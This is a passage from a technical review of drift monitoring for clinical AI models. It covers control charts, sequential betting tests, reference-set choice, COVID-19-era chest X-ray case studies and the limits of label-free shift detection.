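A Bonferroni correction for a year of daily tests would require a p-value below 0.05/365, or about 0.00014, for an alarm. With 2,000 reference images and a daily batch of 200, the gap needed for a Kolmogorov-Smirnov alarm would rise from 10.1 to 16.2 percentage points. To keep it at 10.1 points, the hospital would need about 620 images a day. A permutation test would need about 7,300 shuffles, because with 1,000 its smallest possible p-value is about 0.001 and it could never raise an alarm.

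The correction keeps the chance of one or more false alarms in a year at 5% or less, which is stricter than most hospitals need. It is even stricter when the windows overlap, because it doesn't account for the images the tests share. A hospital could instead test once a month without correction and expect 0.6 false alarms a year, but it might take weeks to notice a new scanner.

### Control charts

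*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) proposes that hospitals monitor AI with control charts, which factories have long used to check a process repeatedly without stopping it for every random fluctuation. A control chart plots a number over time, with limits that mark its normal range. The limits should separate common-cause variation, the unavoidable fluctuation of a stable system, from special-cause variation, which comes from an unexpected change.

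A chart's run length is the time until it raises an alarm, and it should be long on average when nothing has changed. The detection delay is the time from a real change to the alarm, and it should be short. When nothing has changed, a daily test at the 0.05 level has an average run length of only 20 days.

The simplest chart raises an alarm when one day's value lies more than three standard deviations (3σ) from the mean. It ignores earlier days, so it is slow to detect a small, lasting change. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the deviations instead:

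Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − μ₀ − k)

Here xᵢ is the value on day i, μ₀ is its normal mean, and k is an allowance that the software subtracts each day so that ordinary fluctuations do not build up. The chart raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit h. A second sum tracks downward changes in the same way. Common settings are k = σ/2 and h = 4σ. If a new scanner raises the daily value by 1σ, S grows by σ/2 a day on average and reaches the limit after about eight days.

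The table compares the charts for independent, normally distributed daily values.

| Rule | Average days to a false alarm | Average days to detect a lasting change of 1σ |
|---|---|---|
| Daily test at the 0.05 level | 20 | 6 |
| 3σ chart | 370 | 44 |
| CUSUM, h = 4σ | 168 | 8 |
| CUSUM, h = 5σ | 465 | 10 |

The CUSUM chart with the higher limit does better than the 3σ chart in both columns. These figures do not apply to a 30-day window moved forward daily, because its values are not independent. A hospital that wants to use them should enter each day's images only once.

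Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues (2024), mostly researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), tried both charts on radiology images in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control*. They simulated 60 days with 100 images a day. Each day's value was the average cosine similarity between that day's images and the average reference image. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of features point in the same direction. During the first month, up to 1% of the images were of the wrong kind. In the second month, the share rose to between 3% and 5% in a stream of CT slices, where the wrong images showed the body from another direction. In a stream of chest X-rays, where the wrong images were other types of scan, it rose to between 2% and 4%.

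The 3σ chart flagged one day in the CT stream, a week after the change, and then returned to normal. CUSUM detected the change after two to four days in the CT stream and one or two in the X-ray stream, depending on k, with no false alarms. But the paper describes 3σ limits based on the spread of individual images. An average of 100 independent images varies a tenth as much as a single image, so these limits would be far too wide for daily averages and would put the 3σ chart at a disadvantage.

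The absence of false alarms is also weak evidence, because there were only 30 days before the change. A daily test at the 0.05 level would have a 21% chance of raising no false alarms in 30 unchanged days. When the wrong images were children's chest X-rays, CUSUM did raise several false alarms before the change. The journal version, *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (2024), reports that CUSUM detected the switch to children's X-rays within a day with few false alarms. Neither version gives an average run length, which a hospital would need to plan for false alarms.

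*Sequential Multivariate Change Detection with Calibrated and Memoryless False Detection Rates* (Cobb, Van Looveren and Klaise, 2021) describes how to use simulation to directly set the run length of a two-sample test based on maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The method resamples the reference set to simulate many unchanged streams. It then sets a separate threshold for each time step, so that the same share of the streams that have not yet raised an alarm crosses it each time. With daily tests, a share of 1/365 gives one false alarm a year on average. The simulated windows overlap in the same way as the real ones, so the thresholds account for the overlap.

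### Betting against "nothing has changed"

Other methods limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the hospital checks the results. They treat the test as a series of bets that the new images differ from the reference images.

Suppose half of the reference images are brighter than a certain level. In each round, the software takes one new image and one reference image. An imaginary bettor wins if only the new image is above that level, loses if only the reference image is, and otherwise neither wins nor loses. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes half of the current wealth each round, so a win multiplies it by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5.

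If nothing has changed, wins and losses are equally likely, so the bettor's expected wealth stays at 1. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. If more than one in 20 such bettors reached 20 and stopped there, the average wealth of all the bettors would exceed 1, which is impossible in a fair game. The hospital can therefore check the wealth after every image and raise an alarm when it reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

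If a new scanner makes 80% of the new images bright, the bettor wins 40% of the rounds and loses 10%, and the wealth reaches 20 after about 32 rounds. If only 60% are bright, a bettor who stakes half will lose money in the long run, but one who stakes a fifth will reach 20 after about 300 rounds. A practical test therefore has to learn what to bet on and how much to stake. *From Approachability Residuals to Anytime-Valid Evidence* (2026) gives the general rule:

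Kₜ = Kₜ₋₁ × (1 + λₜ [gₜ(Xₜ) − gₜ(Yₜ)])

Kₜ is the wealth after round t, and Xₜ and Yₜ are the two images. The function gₜ scores each image between −1/2 and 1/2, and λₜ, which has the same range, sets the stake. The software must choose gₜ and λₜ before it sees the round's images, or the bet would not be fair. *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting* (2021) proposes a way to choose the bets without knowing what kind of difference to expect, and *Sequential Predictive Two-Sample and Independence Testing* (2023) develops a version based on predictions.

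The guarantee makes late changes slower to detect. If the bettor's wealth has fallen to 0.01 by the time the scanner changes, it has to grow 2,000-fold instead of 20-fold. In the example with 80% bright images, that takes about 82 rounds instead of 32.

### A classifier that learns from the stream

For this reason, Jang, Park and colleagues (2022) reject such a lifetime guarantee in *Sequential Covariate Shift Detection Using Classifier Two-Sample Tests*. Their method adapts the classifier two-sample test (C2ST) to a stream. At each step, the classifier guesses which of two images is new and which comes from the reference set. The software records whether the guesses were right, and only then trains the classifier on the two images.

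Each new image is used first to test the classifier and then to train it, so the method doesn't need a held-out set or a newly trained network for every batch. The software raises an alarm when the confidence interval for the classifier's recent accuracy excludes 50%. With 200 recent guesses and a significance level of 0.05, this happens when 115 or more guesses are correct, or when 85 or fewer are.

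Jang and colleagues prove a limit on false alarms at each step but not over the whole life of the monitor, so repeated testing remains a problem. They report a manageable number of false alarms in experiments on everyday photographs, wildlife camera images and computer code. A hospital would face a further difficulty because the method draws its reference images from a fixed set. At 131 new images a day, it would make 2,000 draws in about 15 days and reuse images more and more often. A classifier that had memorised the reused images could then exceed 50% accuracy without any shift.

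*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025), a monitoring system from Johns Hopkins University, combines betting with a limit on the average run length. It gives each new case a p-value based on how strange the case is compared with earlier ones. If nothing has changed, these p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A bet on low values multiplies the wealth by 1.5 − p, so a p-value of 0.1 multiplies it by 1.4 and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6.

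The software can detect late changes by, in effect, starting a new bettor with a wealth of 1 at every step and raising an alarm when the bettors' combined wealth reaches a limit c. The average time to a false alarm is then at least c steps. Prinster and colleagues set c to 20,000. If each image is one step, 20,000 steps take about five months at 131 images a day. At that rate, a hospital that wanted at most one false alarm a year on average would need a limit of about 48,000.

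On three tabular datasets, this version detected a change in the relation between inputs and labels after an average of 102 to 157 cases. The version that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1% took 115 to 192. WATCH can also adapt to mild changes. An ordinary betting monitor raised an alarm when the researchers slightly brightened fewer than half of the CIFAR-10 images, but WATCH raised one only when they strongly brightened 70% of the images.

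However, WATCH's main monitor needs correct labels. Without them, a hospital could use only the secondary monitor, which tracks the inputs and does not adapt to harmless changes. WATCH does not show that this monitor works on clinical images.

### Significance and size

Frequent alarms also have causes other than repeated testing. In *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI*, Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues (2024) plotted daily p-values from an MMD test and from a set of Kolmogorov-Smirnov and chi-square tests on chest X-rays at Massachusetts General Hospital. Both sets of p-values repeatedly crossed the alarm threshold when, in the researchers' view, no substantial shift had occurred, while MMC+, a distance-based metric they had developed, moved smoothly.

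Merkow and colleagues' main explanation is that with enough images, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. The hospital's reference set had 14,936 images, and an average 30-day batch had about 4,300. At those sizes, a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test at the 0.05 level raises an alarm for a gap of only 2.4 percentage points between the two cumulative distributions. Some of the alarms they call false may therefore have been correct detections of small changes.

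P-values are also poorly suited to showing a trend over time. When nothing has changed, a p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its plot should vary over the whole range. Plotting the MMD distance instead would give a fairer comparison with MMC+.

A distance used in place of a p-value still needs a threshold, and it comes with no false alarm guarantee. Merkow and colleagues derived their threshold of 10 from a 1% bound on the chance of a false alarm in each window. With 365 windows a year, that bound allows nearly four false alarms a year on average. Limiting the chance of any false alarm in a year to 5% by the same method would require a threshold of about 85. The bound is only an upper limit, so the actual false alarm rate at 10 may be much lower.

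By contrast, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that hospitals should use tests with explicit error rates, because these are reproducible and fit what regulators ask for. In their scheme, when a test finds a significant change in the data, a second test uses labels to check whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerable amount. For hospitals that run many monitors at once, they suggest procedures that limit the expected share of alarms that are false, which is less strict than trying to prevent every false alarm.

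Their tests assume that the images within each period are independent, and they leave dependence over time to future work. They criticise WATCH-type betting methods for relying on a similar assumption, which hospital data often violate. The same criticism applies to their own tests, especially when windows overlap.

A hospital could reconcile the two sides by setting a tolerance for the size of a shift, as Dolin and colleagues do for lost performance. Suppose the model flags 10% of a very large reference set and 11% of a batch of 4,000, and the hospital considers changes of less than 3 points unimportant. The p-value is about 0.035, so an ordinary test raises an alarm. But the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from about 0 to 2 points, so the hospital can rule out a change that matters. An alarm that sounds only when the whole interval lies above 3 points would account for both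 size and chance, though it would still need a correction for daily use.

### Choosing and replacing the reference set

Seasonal changes can trigger alarms even when a monitor has the right threshold. Suppose a hospital's model flags pneumonia in 14% of X-rays in winter and 8% in summer. With a fixed reference set from winter, the monitor will raise an alarm every summer. With a rolling reference set taken from the previous month, it is more likely to raise one in spring and autumn, when the share of flagged X-rays changes fastest. A reference set covering a whole year includes every season, but no single month will match its mix of X-rays.

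Comparing each month with the same month a year earlier avoids most false alarms from seasonal changes, if the hospital has enough old images. Feng and colleagues suggest predicting each value from known causes such as the season, then charting the difference between the observed and predicted values. *Context-Aware Drift Detection* (2022) builds a similar idea into the two-sample test by testing for changes that a known context does not explain.

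Slow drift is a stronger reason to keep a fixed reference set. Suppose the share of flagged images starts at 10% and rises by half a percentage point a month, and the hospital takes 4,000 images a month. A comparison with the previous month will usually miss the change, because the standard error of the difference is about 0.7 points. After a year, a comparison with the original images will show a rise of 6 points, which is easy to detect. A hospital could run both comparisons, using the monthly one to help date sudden changes.

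The fixed set will eventually stop describing the hospital's normal images. As with MMC+, the hospital should replace it only after an audit, not after a fixed number of months. Merkow and colleagues write that resetting MMC+ restored "model stability", but the reset changed the standard of comparison, not the model.

A planned scanner replacement gives the hospital time to arrange the labels for an audit. The hospital should also keep the old reference set, because small changes that are each acceptable can add up to a large one. If it changes the encoder, it must recompute the features of every reference image, because features from different encoders are not comparable.

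### What hospitals report from monitoring

The Mayo Clinic has published one of the few detailed accounts of monitoring in live use. In *State of the AI*, Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) describe 17 radiology algorithms that the clinic developed and runs more than 10,000 times a week in total. Software sends daily alerts about technical failures, and staff review usage, failures and data drift every week. Each algorithm also has an annual review.

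The team draws control charts of how often each algorithm runs, with limits based on earlier years. It checks scanner settings and patient demographics with Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests, chi-square tests and a measure of distance between distributions. A new scanner model or a setting outside its previous range also triggers an alert. Cook and colleagues do not describe a two-sample test on the images' features or report how many of their alerts were false.

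The simple counts revealed real faults. Weekly runs of two algorithms dropped to zero, in one case because someone had changed the description attached to the scans, so the system no longer sent them to the algorithm. Another algorithm, which outlines arteries in the head and neck, often failed to produce any output. An annual review traced most of these failures to a new type of CT scanner, and then to the very large images and thin slices it often produced. Specialists took a median of 44 minutes on these cases without the algorithm's output and 19 minutes with it.

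This acquisition shift visibly stopped the algorithm. A shift that produced plausible but wrong outlines would not have raised the failure count, although the clinic's alert for new scanner models might have flagged it. Batch tests would also be slow for nine of the 17 algorithms, which each run fewer than 60 times a week and would need more than eight weeks to collect 500 exams.

*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* tested a more statistical monitor on past images rather than in live use. At one British hospital trust, it compared the features of 898 chest X-rays with their average and flagged 78 as outliers. Most of these had problems such as poor positioning. The method set its threshold from the same images, near the cutoff for the most unusual 10%, so it would flag nearly a tenth of almost any collection. The number of outliers is therefore not evidence for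 or against a shift.

FAMOS also ran CUSUM charts on the outputs of two commercial AI products. The study used each patient's age and sex to predict how likely the AI was to report a given finding, then accumulated evidence that the odds of reporting it had doubled or halved. If the expected probability is 10%, for example, each positive output adds 0.60 to the chart for doubled odds and each negative output subtracts 0.10. The researchers used 5,000 simulated streams to set each chart's chance of a false alarm over the study at 5%.

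The charts signalled a change for three findings from one product and one from the other. The researchers did not correct for the number of charts and acknowledge that some signals may be due to chance. If they had run 80 charts, two for each of 40 findings, chance alone would have produced about four signals.

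## What the pandemic did to chest X-ray monitors

The signals in the FAMOS study are hard to judge because nobody knows whether anything had changed at those hospitals. Researchers know what changed in a simulation, but only because they chose it. The COVID-19 pandemic was a real shift with a known date, reaching North American hospitals in March 2020. Many of them had already stored years of X-rays, reports and patient details, so researchers could replay the images in order and see when a monitor would have raised an alarm.

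### What changed in March 2020

Kore and colleagues describe two changes at their hospitals in Ontario. COVID-19 typically produces hazy or solid white patches in both lungs, a pattern that was uncommon before the pandemic but rapidly became more common from March 2020. Meanwhile, under public health rules, fewer patients came in with other illnesses. Both changes were obvious to radiologists, so a monitor that missed them would be of little use.

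Hospitals also changed how they took X-rays. *Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Trends in Cardiothoracic Imaging* (Capaccione, Huang and colleagues, 2022) compared the period from 11 March to 8 June 2020 with the same months of 2019 at a university hospital in New York and two affiliated hospitals. Chest X-rays fell from 480 to 406 a day, but portable ones, which staff can take at the bedside, rose from 266 to 320. All other chest X-rays therefore fell from 214 to 86. At the university hospital, nearly all the patients admitted had COVID-19.

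The pandemic combined a new disease with a prevalence shift, a subgroup shift and an acquisition shift. An alarm in March 2020 shows that a test can detect the combination, but not which part triggered the alarm. The combined shift was also much larger than one caused by a software update or a slow change in the neighbourhood, so detecting it is weak evidence that a test would detect those smaller shifts.

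### The first wave in Ontario

Kore and colleagues ran their test on the January 2016 to December 2020 archive of Trillium Health Partners, the hospital system in Mississauga. They compared 500 images from each of their moving 30-day periods, set 30 days apart, using an MMD test on the autoencoder's features and the classifier's outputs together. When too few patients came for imaging, they lengthened the periods until each contained 500 images, as a hospital waiting for enough data would have to do.

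The p-value fell below 0.05 some time after the first wave began, and again some time after it ended. Some delay is unavoidable because a 30-day period fills with changed images only gradually, and longer periods increase the delay.

With 500 images in each set, the same test had missed simulated shifts in which half of the second set was drawn only from men, so the pandemic evidently changed the images much more than those simulated shifts did.

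Kore and colleagues did not correct for repeated testing, so four years of monthly tests would produce two or three false alarms on average. But these two alarms are less likely to be false, because they match the rise and fall in the hospitals' own count of COVID-19 patients.

The classifier's average AUROC across its findings barely changed during the first wave, and Kore and colleagues conclude that tracking aggregate performance is a poor way to detect a shift. An average can hide a large drop in a single finding. With 14 findings, a fall from 0.85 to 0.71 in one of them lowers the average by only 0.01, so the stable average can't establish whether the shift was harmless. In one of the team's simulations, which changed the mix of hospital sites, the averaged scores changed by less than 3%, while scores for single findings were more sensitive.

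The AUROC for a single finding is noisy, though. If 15 of 500 images show a finding, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.07. Kore and colleagues left a finding out of the average whenever it had too few predicted positive or negative cases, so the average may not have covered the same findings throughout. COVID-19 was not among the 14 findings, so the AUROC could not show whether the classifier recognised the new disease as abnormal.

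### Eighteen months at Massachusetts General Hospital

Merkow and colleagues tested how a monitor with a fixed reference set would have responded to the pandemic, using 90,581 chest X-ray studies of 60,062 adults taken at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston between July 2019 and June 2021. They trained a model on images from the first three months to detect nine findings, and used images from the next three, October to December 2019, as the reference. They treated the other 18 months as the incoming stream and, for each day, used MMC+ to compare the latest 30 days with the reference.

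MMC+ was steady in January and February 2020. It rose steeply in mid-March, just after Massachusetts declared a state of emergency on 10 March, and stayed high until the data ended. Metadata, image features and model outputs all contributed to the rise.

MMC+ stayed high after ordinary patients returned. *Trends in cancer imaging by indication, care setting, and hospital type* (Zattra, Fraga and colleagues, 2021) reports that one academic and three community hospitals in Massachusetts resumed non-urgent imaging on 3 May 2020. But over the full 18 months, 51% of the images in Merkow and colleagues' stream were portable, compared with 28% in the reference set, and 28% came from inpatients, up from 14%. The high readings were probably correct, because the hospital's X-rays continued to differ from those of late 2019.

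The change differed across the hospital. In the emergency room, MMC+ rose sharply, as it had overall. In an operating room at the outpatient centre, the band around the MMC+ line widened because staff took fewer X-rays, and then no images arrived for 50 days. When imaging resumed, there was no lasting shift. Plotting MMC+ only for the whole hospital would have hidden this difference.

### How the limit of 10 performed

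Merkow and colleagues assessed their alarm limit of 10 on 713 daily windows, 234 from before the emergency and 479 from after it. Their published rates for the 18-month stream are consistent with 97 windows below 10 and 452 at or above it. Only about 69 of the stream's windows ended before 10 March 2020, so MMC+ must have been below 10 in at least 28 windows after that date. If every window after the declaration should have triggered an alarm, the limit missed about 6% of them. Most of the misses probably came in the first few weeks, when older images still made up much of each window.

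The 234 windows provide limited evidence about false alarms. About 165 come from 2019, when the images belonged to the training or reference sets. Of the other 69, only 40 contain no reference images, and those 40 cover just over two months.

The team also calculated the model's AUROC for each finding in every window and counted it as normal if it was within three standard deviations of its mean in the reference period. The table shows the share of windows with a normal AUROC and the direction performance moved after mid-March 2020.

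| Finding | Normal when MMC+ was below 10 | Normal when MMC+ was 10 or above | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 71.1% | 4.9% | Fell and stayed low |
| Lung opacity | 82.5% | 10.0% | Improved from May |
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 90.7% | 38.5% | Improved slightly |
| Other pleural findings | 97.9% | 48.7% | Improved, then dipped around June |
| Pneumonia | 90.7% | 50.7% | Improved slightly |
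| Edema (fluid in the lungs) | 84.5% | 81.0% | Moved both ways |
| Support devices (such as tubes) | 100% | 83.6% | Moved both ways |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) | 100% | 88.5% | Moved both ways |
| Pneumothorax (air around a lung) | 100% | 100% | Fluctuated widely, as before |

The two findings that left their normal range most often, enlarged heart and lung opacity, moved in opposite directions, so a high MMC+ value did not indicate whether patients' results were getting worse or better.

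The AUROC for pneumothorax stayed in its normal range partly because that range was wide. It had already varied a great deal before the pandemic, and only 2.3% of the reference images, about 117 a month, showed a pneumothorax. Averages over all nine findings moved in both directions and would have hidden the drop in performance on enlarged hearts. Averaging may also have hidden drops in Ontario.

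Merkow and colleagues describe performance as consistent while MMC+ was below 10. That is too generous for enlarged hearts, because the AUROC was outside its normal range in 28 of those 97 windows (29%). MMC+ was also still below 10 in at least 28 windows after the declaration. The match may be a coincidence, and whether these are the same windows can't be determined from the published rates. But the AUROC started to fall in mid-March, so the model may have been doing worse on enlarged hearts for about four weeks before MMC+ reached 10.

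### Alarms that stop and alarms that continue

The two monitors behaved differently largely because of their reference sets. Suppose the pandemic permanently changed every image on a single day. With Kore and colleagues' moving periods, the recent period contains only pandemic images after 30 days. The earlier period starts to include them after 60 days and contains nothing else after 90. From then on, the test compares pandemic images with other pandemic images, so the change no longer triggers an alarm, even if nobody has checked the model or fixed anything.

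When the alarm went off at the end of the first wave, the X-rays were presumably becoming more like the pre-pandemic images the model was trained on. A test with a moving reference can therefore raise an alarm because conditions are returning to normal, and staff who saw only the p-value would not know this.

With a fixed reference, the alarm lasts as long as the difference does, but a second change may go unnoticed. If MMC+ is already far above 10 when the hospital buys a new scanner, the metric may move, but the hospital gets no new alarm unless staff have already audited the model and reset the reference.

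The length of the recent period also affects whether a test detects a shift. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) studied a model that predicts deaths in hospital from health records, using data from seven hospitals in the Toronto area. An MMD test on the model's outputs found no shift when they compared the whole pandemic period with earlier data. With a 14-day rolling window, it detected shifts in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown. Over the longer period, more typical weeks may have obscured a few unusual ones.

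### Enlarged hearts and the direction of the beam

Merkow and colleagues use the model's declining performance on enlarged hearts to show why a monitor should track metadata. Before the pandemic, the beam passed from front to back in fewer than 20% of the images. By the middle of 2020, it did so in more than 40%. The heart looks larger than it is in these images because it is further from the detector and the beam spreads on the way. The model's AUROC for enlarged hearts fell as the share of these images rose.

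A change in the mix of views can lower the AUROC even if the model is just as good on each view. Suppose it gives patients with enlarged hearts a score of 0.6 on back-to-front images and 0.9 on front-to-back ones, and gives everyone else 0.2 and 0.7. The ranking is perfect on either view alone, but in the combined data, a healthy patient imaged front to back (0.7) scores higher than an ill patient imaged back to front (0.6). If the view is unrelated to heart size and 20% of images are front to back, this happens in 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of comparisons between a healthy and an ill patient, so the AUROC is 0.84. If 40% are front to back, it happens in 24% of comparisons, and the AUROC drops to 0.76.

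The explanation is plausible, but the dates do not fit well. Merkow and colleagues date the change of view to around June 2020, whereas the AUROC started to fall in mid-March. A 30-day window cannot account for a gap of more than two months. In New York, the share of portable X-rays peaked at the height of the first wave, and staff normally take portable X-rays of bedridden patients from front to back. So the view may have changed in Boston in March too, though the records may not have shown it until later. Alternatively, something else may have caused the early decline, such as sicker patients whose cloudy lungs obscured the outline of the heart.

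Calculating the AUROC separately for each view would help distinguish these explanations. If it stayed the same within each view, the mix of views caused the problem, and the hospital could probably fix it with a separate threshold or correction for each view. If it fell within both views, the hospital would need to look for another cause.

The metadata at least gave the researchers something to investigate, which a p-value from an image test would not have done. They found it by plotting the recorded view. The view had almost no direct weight in MMC+, so the overall score would not have revealed it.

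### One event in 713 windows

The 713 windows overlap so heavily that they contain far less information than 713 separate months would. The 97 windows below 10 amount to about three months of data, and the 452 others to about 15 months, all following the same event.

This makes it hard to tell whether the association with performance is specific to MMC+. An alarm switched on permanently on 10 March 2020 would have sorted the windows in nearly the same way. Any quantity that rose that month and stayed high, such as the hospital's spending on masks, would show a similar association with the model's AUROC. More convincing evidence would come from several unrelated shifts, or from finding that performance was more unusual in the pandemic months with the highest MMC+ values than in the others.

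The normal range for AUROC is also uncertain because, like the scale of MMC+, it is based on only three months of data. The reference images also served as validation data for the model, so its AUROC on them may be slightly too high. Later months would then look worse even without a shift.

The labels at both hospitals came from software that reads radiologists' reports, a program called CheXpert in Ontario and a large language model in Boston. Merkow and colleagues had checked their software on the hospital's data and found it highly accurate for most findings. But in 2020 radiologists had to describe a new disease, and changes in their wording could have affected the labels.

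Such errors can make a model appear to be failing. Suppose a model ranks every ill patient above every healthy one, but a fifth of the patients labelled ill are typical healthy patients. The measured AUROC is then 0.90 instead of 1. Labels for enlarged hearts may be especially prone to error, because a radiologist who knows that a front-to-back image exaggerates the heart's size may hesitate to call it enlarged.

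Merkow and colleagues also dropped five findings because they could not extract the labels consistently. One was consolidation, the solid white patches typical of COVID-19 pneumonia, so the results leave out a finding that the pandemic probably affected directly. Four of the researchers work for Microsoft, which has applied for a patent on parts of the method. A replication by another group at another hospital would be more useful than additional time windows from this hospital.

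### Other models in the same period

A few studies followed other models through the pandemic, but none ran a two-sample test on images. *A Prospective Observational Study to Investigate Performance of a Chest X-ray* describes a model for detecting COVID-19 that 12 American hospitals began running on live X-rays in November 2020. Patients with confirmed COVID-19 accounted for 20.4% of the 683 images from the first week and 4.8% of the 5,335 images from January to mid-March 2021. The researchers selected the images somewhat differently in the two periods, but most of the drop probably reflects a real change in prevalence.

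Performance nevertheless did not change over the 19 weeks, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *AI-based tools still under development regarding COVID-19* (2022). An output-based test would probably have raised an alarm anyway. Staff would have had some reason to investigate, because precision falls when prevalence falls, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

A model's performance can also change later than its patient population does. *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift* studies a model that predicts which patients in a British emergency department will need admission to hospital. When the pandemic began, fewer patients walked in or came with injuries, and the average age rose. The model's AUROC did not drop significantly in the first few weeks, but then showed a small, significant drop. A test on the patients' data might have given some warning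 of this, although weekly figures based on fewer patients could have hidden an earlier decline.

Not every loss of accuracy during the pandemic was necessarily caused by it. In *Assessment of a deep learning model for COVID-19 classification on chest radiographs*, Shenouda, Flerlage et al. (2023) at the University of Chicago tested a classifier that colleagues had developed on X-rays from the first year of the pandemic. Its AUROC was 0.76 on the original test images and 0.67 on images from 5,893 other patients at the same institution, taken up to January 2022. New variants and vaccines would have been an obvious explanation for the drop.

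But when the team kept only the new patients whose X-rays dated from the same months as the original ones, the AUROC was still 0.66. Restricting both groups to unvaccinated patients did not close the gap either, and disease severity did not differ significantly between the two groups. The classifier did about as well on portable images (0.68) as on those from fixed machines (0.69), so portable equipment did not explain the gap. Shenouda and colleagues suspect that the classifier had overfitted to its original data. If so, it was probably never as accurate on new patients as the first figure suggested.

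## Whether a detected shift means worse performance

At Massachusetts General Hospital, the pandemic alarm coincided with better performance on lung opacity and worse performance on enlarged hearts. Some shifts cannot affect a model's performance. Performance can also drop without any sign of it in the images or the predictions.

### Shifts that cannot change a prediction

Most classifiers compute their outputs from an image's features in one final step:

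z = Wh + b

In the equation z = Wh + b, h is the list of features, W is a table of weights with one row for each output, b is a list of constants, and z is a list of raw scores, which the software converts into probabilities. The null space of W is the set of changes in the features that W turns into zero. If δ is such a change, then W(h + δ) + b = Wh + b, so every score, probability and decision stays the same.

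Suppose a model has two features and one output, with W = [1 0] and b = 0. An image with features (2, 5) gets a score of 1 × 2 + 0 × 5 = 2. A new scanner then adds 10 to the second feature of every image. The same patient's features become (2, 15), but the score is still 2. If the second feature normally varies by only a few units, a feature-based test would detect the change from a handful of images, but an output-based test could never detect it because the scores don't change. As long as the correct labels also stay the same, the model makes the same errors as before.

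*Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks* (Cook, Zare and Gader, 2020) points out that every layer with more inputs than outputs has a null space. If a final layer has 1,024 features and five outputs, the features can change in at least 1,019 independent directions without changing the outputs. *ViM* (2022) reports that detectors of unfamiliar images work less well when they use only a classifier's outputs, and examines the information lost between features and outputs.

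The pathology model that Guan and Zhou studied is an extreme case because it summarises each image as 512 numbers, but its prediction depends on only one direction in that 512-dimensional space. That direction measures how much closer the image is to a description of tumour tissue than to one of normal tissue. This helps explain why a large shift at one hospital did not lower AUROC. At the hospital where AUROC fell, the shift had moved the scores of tumour and normal images closer together, around 0.5.

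Harmless shifts also occur in tabular data. *When to Trust a PFN* describes four datasets, one of them on hospital readmission of diabetes patients, in which MMD and four other detectors easily distinguished new data from old. In all four, accuracy fell by less than 4.8 percentage points, the study's threshold for harm. The study measured harm only by accuracy, however, so the predicted probabilities could still have become less reliable.

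### Harm that no label-free test can detect

Radiologists often call a heart enlarged if it is more than half as wide as the chest. Suppose a hospital raises this limit from 0.50 to 0.55 of the chest's width, and its patients have only two kinds of heart.

| Heart width divided by chest width | Share of patients | Model's answer | Correct label before | Correct label after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
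| 0.52 | 10% | Enlarged | Enlarged | Normal |
| 0.45 | 90% | Normal | Normal | Normal |

The model's accuracy drops from 100% to 90%, and every heart it flags is now a false positive. A test without labels can use only the first three columns, which have not changed.

*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) simulated pure concept shift in two kinds of risk data. None of its label-free measures changed at all in any time window. Such measures cannot respond to pure concept shift, so the result confirms that the software works as intended but adds no independent evidence.

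Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved a more general limit in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Even someone who knows the exact distribution of the reference images and their labels, and the exact distribution of the new images, cannot work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new images without assumptions that determine P(Y | X), the probability of each label for a given image.

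This limit matters even when the images do change. Suppose 10% of patients are ill, and an X-ray shows a patch in 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones. A model that flags every patch flags 17% of patients and misclassifies 11%. The share of X-rays with a patch then rises to 24%. If the disease has become more common and looks the same as before, 20% of patients are now ill and the error rate is 12%. But the extra patches may have another cause that leaves the chance of illness unchanged for patients with a patch (47%) and without one (2.4%). The error rate is then 14.5%. The unlabelled images are identical in both cases, so no method that uses only those images can give the correct error rate in both.

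The estimators that Flühmann and colleagues tried on chest X-rays included average thresholded confidence (ATC). Garg and colleagues, who developed ATC, acknowledge that it too must fail on some shifts.

Disagreement over labels is common in chest X-ray data. Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020), in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, compared the original labels of the NIH collection with labels that other groups later gave the same images. They measured agreement with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, which is 100% when two sets of labels match perfectly. For pneumonia it was as low as 10%. Some of the disagreement arose because one of the other groups counted any lung opacity as pneumonia. If a hospital adopted such a definition, the correct label would change for many patients while the images stayed the same.

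Cohen and colleagues conclude that chest X-ray models fail at new hospitals because of a shift in the labels, not the images. Over half of the findings transfer well and the rest are erratic, which they argue would not happen if only the images had shifted. But a change in the images can also affect some findings more than others. The direction of the X-ray beam, for example, particularly affects the detection of enlarged hearts. The relabelled images are stronger evidence because only their labels differ.

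### Thirty alterations and one inert control

The null-space argument proves that a feature alarm can be harmless, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Badea and colleagues investigated this with two public chest X-ray models from the TorchXRayVision library, one trained on the CheXpert dataset and the other on MIMIC-CXR. Each model computes 1,024 features and has 18 outputs, of which the researchers used five: enlarged heart, collapsed lung tissue, consolidation, fluid in the lungs and fluid around them.

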